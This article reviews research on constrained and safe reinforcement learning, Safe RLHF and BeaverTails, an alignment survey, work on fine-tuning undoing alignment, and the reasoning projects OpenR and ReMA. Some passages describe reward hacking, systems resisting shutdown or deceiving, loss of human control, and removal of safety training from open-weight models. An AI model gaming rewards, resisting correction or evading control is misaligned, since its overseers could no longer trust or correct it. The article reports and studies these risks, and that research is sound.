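MACPO's theorem assumes exact advantages and a check on every possible situation. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) point out in *SafeDiSTL* that the working program doesn't check every situation. It also estimates advantages from a sample, approximates the constraints and tries only a limited number of step lengths, so it cannot guarantee that every run stays within the limit. The theorem doesn't cover MAPPO-Lagrangian.

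Their own method, SafeDiSTL, handles costs that apply to a team as a whole. They compared it with the two older methods and with MAPPO. In one task, three agents push a package past an obstacle without letting the package touch it. In another, four agents pass through narrow gaps while staying within communication range. The table gives the results as percentages of test runs.

| Task | Method | Reached goal | Kept limit throughout | Both |
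|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, one obstacle | MAPPO (no limit) | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| | MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| | SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |
| Narrow gaps | MAPPO (no limit) | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | MACPO | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| | SafeDiSTL | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |

MACPO did badly in this test, but the test did not suit it. In MACPO's theory, each agent's cost depends on its own action, whereas a package hitting an obstacle is a cost to the whole team. If all three agents receive the same penalty, they may all stop pushing. In a third task, on road traffic, MACPO never exceeded the congestion limit and MAPPO-Lagrangian hardly ever did, but both completed fewer than half as many trips as MAPPO, while SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many.

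Wang and Yang both co-wrote the HATRPO and MACPO papers, and Yang is the corresponding author on both. Weinan Zhang co-wrote neither, although both papers have co-authors from his university. One of them, Ying Wen, had worked with Wang and Yang on the StarCraft network BiCNet. The author lists do not show who supervised whom. SafeDiSTL cites a 2023 journal article for MACPO, and that article lists Yang as an author but not Wang.

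### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of constraint to a language model. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model with a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers.

The language model first learns to imitate good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If one answer scores r points more than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−r)), so a one-point lead gives a probability of 73 per cent. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour before this stage.

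A single score must combine qualities that can conflict, such as helpfulness and safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Annotators who must pick one winner have to decide for themselves how much each quality counts. Dai and colleagues instead asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements.

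### The BeaverTails data

The method of collecting these judgements came from a companion project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answer questions written to provoke harmful answers. More than 70 annotators first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

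The larger release has 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 333,963 safety labels covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. On average, 3.3 people labelled each pair. Annotators agreed on 82 per cent of the safety labels but on only 62 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 61 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons.

Dai and colleagues report that asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement among annotators to 69 per cent for helpfulness and 67 per cent for safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. This advantage looks less secure because agreement in BeaverTails was no better than for the single question, though the two sets of answers differ.

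### The cost model and its multiplier

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, but a limit needs a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below. A cost of 2 means the model predicts an 88 per cent probability that the answer is harmful.

Their original goal was a cost of zero or less for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure this for everything a model might write, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which left a margin. The multiplier changes by

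ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − limit).

If λ = 1, α = 0.04, the average cost is −1 and the limit is −3, ln λ rises by 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero and sets no maximum. The language model then trains on reward minus λ times cost, with the result divided by 1 + λ to keep the training signal about the same size.

Neither Jun Wang nor Weinan Zhang is an author of *Safe RLHF* or *BeaverTails*. On both papers, every author, including Yang, gives Peking University as their address. The multiplier doesn't show that the idea came from Wang's bidding research, because constrained optimisation is a standard technique. Gu and colleagues trace the usual framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and Dai and colleagues take their objective from a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow and others. The MACPO paper, which Yang wrote with Wang two years earlier, is a more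 direct connection to Wang.

### Three rounds of training in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and named the three resulting models Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model with new questions and added the successful ones to the training set.

Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test questions harmful, against 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. In direct comparisons, human judges also rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, they would prefer its answers about 89 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. The team wrote or selected the test questions itself, and some came from the same attacks that had supplied training questions. The tests covered only single questions, not conversations.

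To test whether an adjustable λ helps, the team also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the language model GPT-4, which judged the comparison, still rated the resulting models below Safe RLHF.

### Limits found since

The most serious weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although the second answer is harmful. They also took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers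 were unsafe, and found that further training under the average limit made it no safer. Their alternative counts only costs above zero, which prevents this offsetting, and it reduced the number of unsafe answers.

The limit also applies to the cost model's estimates of harm, not to harm itself. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified about 85 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe.

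Later work has changed other parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticizes it for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

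## The Beijing and Shanghai groups in the age of language models, 2023 to 2026

The Beijing group moved from simulated robots to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. Yang and his students there study how to align language models and why alignment fails. Zhang's group in Shanghai made the same move, but he and his colleague Ying Wen, often working with Wang in London, train models to reason and to act as agents.

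### Yang's posts and models

An undated Berggruen Institute profile lists Yang as an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to the profile, he took a leading role in the alignment and open-source work on the models Baichuan2, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI.

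The Peking University International S&T Innovation Center, in Shanghai's Lin-gang area, lists an "LLM Safety Alignment Center" based on his team's research, including Safe RLHF and the BeaverTails data.

### Four aims of alignment

Yang is the corresponding author of a long survey of the field. In it, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, set out four aims, which they abbreviate to RICE:

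- **Robustness:** The system behaves as intended in unusual situations and under attack. A model that refuses a harmful request should still refuse when someone disguises it.
- **Interpretability:** People can understand how the system reaches its decisions, including what happens inside its neural network. Watching its behaviour is not enough if the system may be deceptive.
- **Controllability:** People can direct and correct the system, and it does not resist being shut down.
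- **Ethicality:** The system respects moral and social norms, for example by not discriminating against particular groups.

Ji and colleagues treat robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as intermediate goals that help make a system follow human intentions. They include robustness and controllability partly because a popular alternative, "helpful, honest and harmless", leaves them out. They classify RLHF as mainly serving controllability and ethicality, helping robustness less, and not addressing interpretability.

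The survey also distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flawed reward, as when a bidding program buys accidental clicks. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. When researchers moved the coin away from the end of a level in the video game CoinRun, agents often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Much of the survey therefore covers measures needed besides training, such as testing systems, inspecting their inner workings and regulating their use.

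### Why alignment might not last

Earlier research had found that a little fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, can undo a model's safety training, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed an explanation. (This Wang is Kaile Wang. All the authors, including Yang, were at Peking University.)

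Their argument starts from data compression. A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An efficient code can store the token that follows in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. Better predictions give shorter codes, so one can treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data.

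The model has to compress the pretraining text, the much smaller alignment dataset and any data added later, all together. In the simplified version that Ji and colleagues analyse, the code follows the frequencies in the combined data, so each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. By their theorem, when someone adds a small third dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining text and ten million of alignment data, k is 100,000.

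They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the stiff spring a little and the soft one a lot, because the force is the same in both:

F = k₁ · Δl₁ = k₂ · Δl₂.

Here k₁ and k₂ are the stiffnesses of the springs, and Δl₁ and Δl₂ are the distances they stretch. A dataset's size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in the model's fit to that dataset corresponds to the stretch. Ji and colleagues call the resulting tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity".

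The weakest step is the assumption that the model compresses all its data together. In practice, models are trained on the datasets in order, and the most recent one has far more influence than its size would suggest. Otherwise a few thousand examples could hardly turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The theorem also requires the data to follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for most of the total. Ji and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation of their theory.

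### Resistance and rebound

The first of two sets of experiments on this idea tests whether it is easier to move a model back towards its earlier behaviour than forwards. The team fine-tuned three models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B) on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers generated by later ones, and vice versa. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers, was lower in all 27 comparisons when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers.

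The size of the difference varied widely. For Llama3-8B on one dataset, the losses were 0.2268 backwards and 0.3229 forwards, but for Llama2-7B on another they were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions also use different texts, so the backward loss may be lower because the earlier copies produced more predictable answers. Since even the earliest copy had already had some fine-tuning, the test did not return any model fully to its pretrained state.

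In the second experiment, the team tested for a rebound. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. In one task, good behaviour meant writing positive film reviews, and in the other it meant giving safe answers, which the team scored with the cost model from Safe RLHF. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a few bad examples, then more slowly, and ended up lower.

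The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models, tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining, tested at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Both trends fit the theory, though the second covers only a 50 per cent increase in data.

This experiment is more persuasive, but it does not establish that the models were returning to their pretraining behaviour. The bad examples directly taught them to be unsafe or negative, so they could have become worse simply by learning from those examples. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing the effect across all of pretraining and alignment. The experiments show that training can easily restore a model's old behaviour, but they contain no evidence that the model wants to keep it, so "resist" does not imply intention.

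If the effect holds for stronger models, it matters most for those whose weights anyone can download, because users could easily remove the safety training. Ji and colleagues suggest removing harmful material from the pretraining data, but consider this expensive.

### Alignment results from 2026

Yang's group at Peking University has also studied models that reason at length before they answer. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on incomplete or misleading pictures, using 5,000 prompts of increasing complexity. The slower models were more likely than faster chat models to invent plausible details to support a false answer. They tended to follow one line of thought from a flawed premise, while the faster models considered more alternatives and were more cautious.

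In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models representing different cultures propose and revise written guidelines. Each model scores proposals by how well they fit its own culture's values and how acceptable they are to the other models. The aim is to reach a Nash equilibrium, as in the mean-field work. Fine-tuning on these negotiations reduced the measured distance between cultures by 95.53 per cent in the best case.

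### Zhang and Ying Wen in Shanghai

Zhang now has posts at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Muning Wen, one of his former doctoral students, is a research assistant professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong. The papers on Muning Wen's website give an idea of the group's interests, which include multi-agent learning, language models that operate phone apps by calling functions, and reinforcement learning for language-model agents. Ying Wen, also at Shanghai Jiao Tong, co-wrote many of these papers. He and Zhang worked with Wang on two reasoning projects, OpenR and ReMA.

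### OpenR

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. Jun Wang is the first author of *OpenR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which presents open-source software for experimenting with the same ideas.

OpenR treats a solution to a maths problem as a series of decisions. The situation is the question plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. The reward comes from a process reward model, a second network that estimates after each step whether the solution is still correct. A reward based only on the final answer would not show where a long solution went wrong.

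Training this second network requires solutions with every step marked right or wrong, and marking them by hand is expensive. OpenR therefore generates some of the labels automatically, using a method from earlier research. A language model completes a partial solution several times, and if none of the attempts reaches the known answer, the partial solution probably contains an error. The program can find the first error in a 16-step solution with four such checks. It starts at step 8, then tries step 12 if the steps so far can still lead to the right answer, or step 4 if they can't.

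The process reward model then provides rewards for the language model during training. It also guides a search when the trained model answers a question, and OpenR offers two main methods for this search. In best-of-N, the language model writes N complete solutions and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, the program scores the candidates after every step and continues only from the best ones.

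Wang and colleagues report that guided search improved results by about 10 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems for high-school students. Best-of-N and beam search both clearly beat a simple majority vote among the answers. Best-of-N did better with less computation, and beam search matched or beat it with more.

There is less evidence for the training half. When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem (how many divisors 196 has), its rewards rose steadily for about six hours. This shows that the software works, but it doesn't show that the model learned to reason. On MATH500, the rewards rose but fluctuated, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the algorithm needed improvement. They describe OpenR as the first open-source framework to explore o1's core methods with reinforcement learning. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey by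 other researchers, lists it among four significant open-source efforts of this kind.

### ReMA: one agent plans, another solves

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies multi-agent reinforcement learning to the reasoning process itself, dividing it between a planner, which decides how to approach a problem, and a solver, which follows the plan and writes out the answer. Wang and Zhang are co-authors, and Ying Wen is a corresponding author.

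In the basic version, the two agents are separate copies of one language model. They take turns learning while the other is frozen, so neither has to adapt to a partner that is also changing. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, -0.5 for a wrong one, and -1 for a wrong one if it also fails to mark its final answer in the required format. The planner's reward is the solver's average correctness over several attempts, minus 1 if the planner gives away an answer itself.

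Wan and colleagues trained ReMA on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on seven problem sets, six of them from sources not used in training. They also trained it to judge which of two answers is better. They compared ReMA with the untrained model prompted to think step by step, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), and a single model trained with RL to write a plan before its solution. The table gives average scores in per cent.

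| Task | Base model | Prompt only | RL | RL with a plan | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama 3 8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Judging | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 70.2 |

ReMA leads in four of the five rows, usually by a point or two. In the last row it scores below both RL baselines, although Wan and colleagues write that it beat every baseline on average. Its largest lead, for Qwen in maths, comes almost entirely from solving five more problems, three in a set of 30 and two in a set of 40, because the average weights small and large sets equally. ReMA also uses two copies of the model where the baselines use one, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters.

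In a second version, the planner and solver take turns several times. They share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. This version's average score over the seven maths sets rose by about five points during training, but the results depended heavily on settings such as the maximum number of turns. With some settings, the model repeated itself endlessly or produced empty answers.

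### Lazy agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), led by Zhiwei Zhang of Pennsylvania State University, later found a more basic problem with this version of ReMA. The solver often copied or summarised the planner's text, or wrote nothing. As training went on, the solver's influence on the rest of the conversation fell almost to zero, and the planner did nearly everything.

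They trace this partly to the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn one earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter one counts three times as much. Conversations with a lazy solver tend to be short, so training favours them.

In their tests, ReMA averaged 52.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 55.1 for a single agent trained by RL. With 14 billion parameters, the scores were 57.2 and 58.1. The comparison is flawed because four of the seven ReMA scores for the smaller model are identical to those Wan and colleagues had published for the basic version, which was trained on different data. Even so, the comparison casts doubt on whether dividing the work helped.

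Zhang and colleagues removed the division by the number of turns, rewarded steps that influenced later ones, and let the solver discard its earlier work and start again. Their version reached 58.4 and 62.5 per cent, ahead of the single agent at both sizes. Two agents can therefore do better than one, but only with training that keeps both working. All these tests used small models released in 2024, so the scores are useful for comparing training methods but don't show what leading models could do by 2026.

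### A case for agents as the path to general AI

In 2026, Wang and Zhang co-wrote a broader case for dividing work among agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at all kinds of intellectual work. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that systems of specialised agents are a better way to reach AGI than making a single model ever larger. Zhang is the corresponding author, and Wang is fourth of the five authors.

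They first argue that a single model has to compromise. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, whose ideal value is 0 for one task and 2 for another. If the error on each task is the squared distance from the ideal value, the best single setting is 1, which gives an error of 1 on both tasks, while two specialist models would have no error.

The second argument is that specialists need less data. If a task has D independent dimensions, a learner with no built-in information about the task's structure has an error that shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), where N is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes 2ᴰ times as much data, or about a million times as much with 20 dimensions. If the task splits into parts with five dimensions each, each specialist needs only 32 times as much data to halve its error.

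A router must also send each problem to the right specialist. It makes more mistakes as the number of specialists grows, so Liao and colleagues conclude that the best number is neither very small nor very large. They extend the analysis to networks in which agents pass results to one another and an early error can grow along the way. For these networks, they recommend agents that check or vote on results before important decisions.

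The mathematics supports a much weaker claim than the conclusion. The specialists start with a correct division of the problem, while the single model has to learn without knowing that structure. Real neural networks can find such structure themselves. The data argument also assumes models large enough to fit all their training examples, and a model of that size may not need to compromise between tasks. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent systems often fail and blame poor design. The lazy solver in ReMA shows how hard good design can be, even with only two agents.

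### What they have written about risk

The main text of the position paper recommends more research on agentic systems and does not discuss the risks of AGI. Wang touched on safety in *OpenR*, where he and his co-authors called o1 a step forward for safety and alignment because step-by-step thinking offers new ways to build in human values. They also noted that o1 did better on safety evaluations and resisted more attempts to get round its rules. Yang's group found that slower models can be less truthful, which complicates this view, although the finding concerns misleading pictures and not harmful requests.

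*AI Alignment* takes a much graver view. Ji and colleagues describe a path to catastrophe in which people build superintelligent systems, the systems pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human values, and people lose control of the future. They consider the likelihood of these steps "non-trivial" and present alignment research as a response. Yang was responsible for the survey as corresponding author, though it has more than 20 authors and is not a personal statement of his views.

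Yang's group has also recently studied the dangers of agents' growing abilities. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which Yang co-authored, is about agents that can acquire new software tools as they work. Each tool makes an agent more useful but also makes its mistakes more serious. The paper presents a program that predicts what might happen if the agent had a particular tool, withholds dangerous tools and intervenes if the agent still attempts something harmful.

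### Who still writes with whom

Wang has worked with the Shanghai group without a break. In 2024 he, Zhang and Ying Wen published OpenR and two other papers on search and reinforcement learning for language models, followed by ReMA in 2025. Wang and Zhang are also co-authors of the 2026 position paper, but Ying Wen is not. Author names need checking here too, because *HammerBench*, one of Zhang's 2025 papers, lists two different people called Jun Wang.

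Yang's papers with the others seem to have stopped earlier. On Muning Wen's list, the latest papers with Yang, Wang, Zhang and Ying Wen all as co-authors are the journal version of MALib and a survey of large sequence models for decision-making, both from 2023. None of the other three co-authored any of Yang's seven 2026 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. The archive does not cover the main machine-learning conferences, so there may be joint papers elsewhere.
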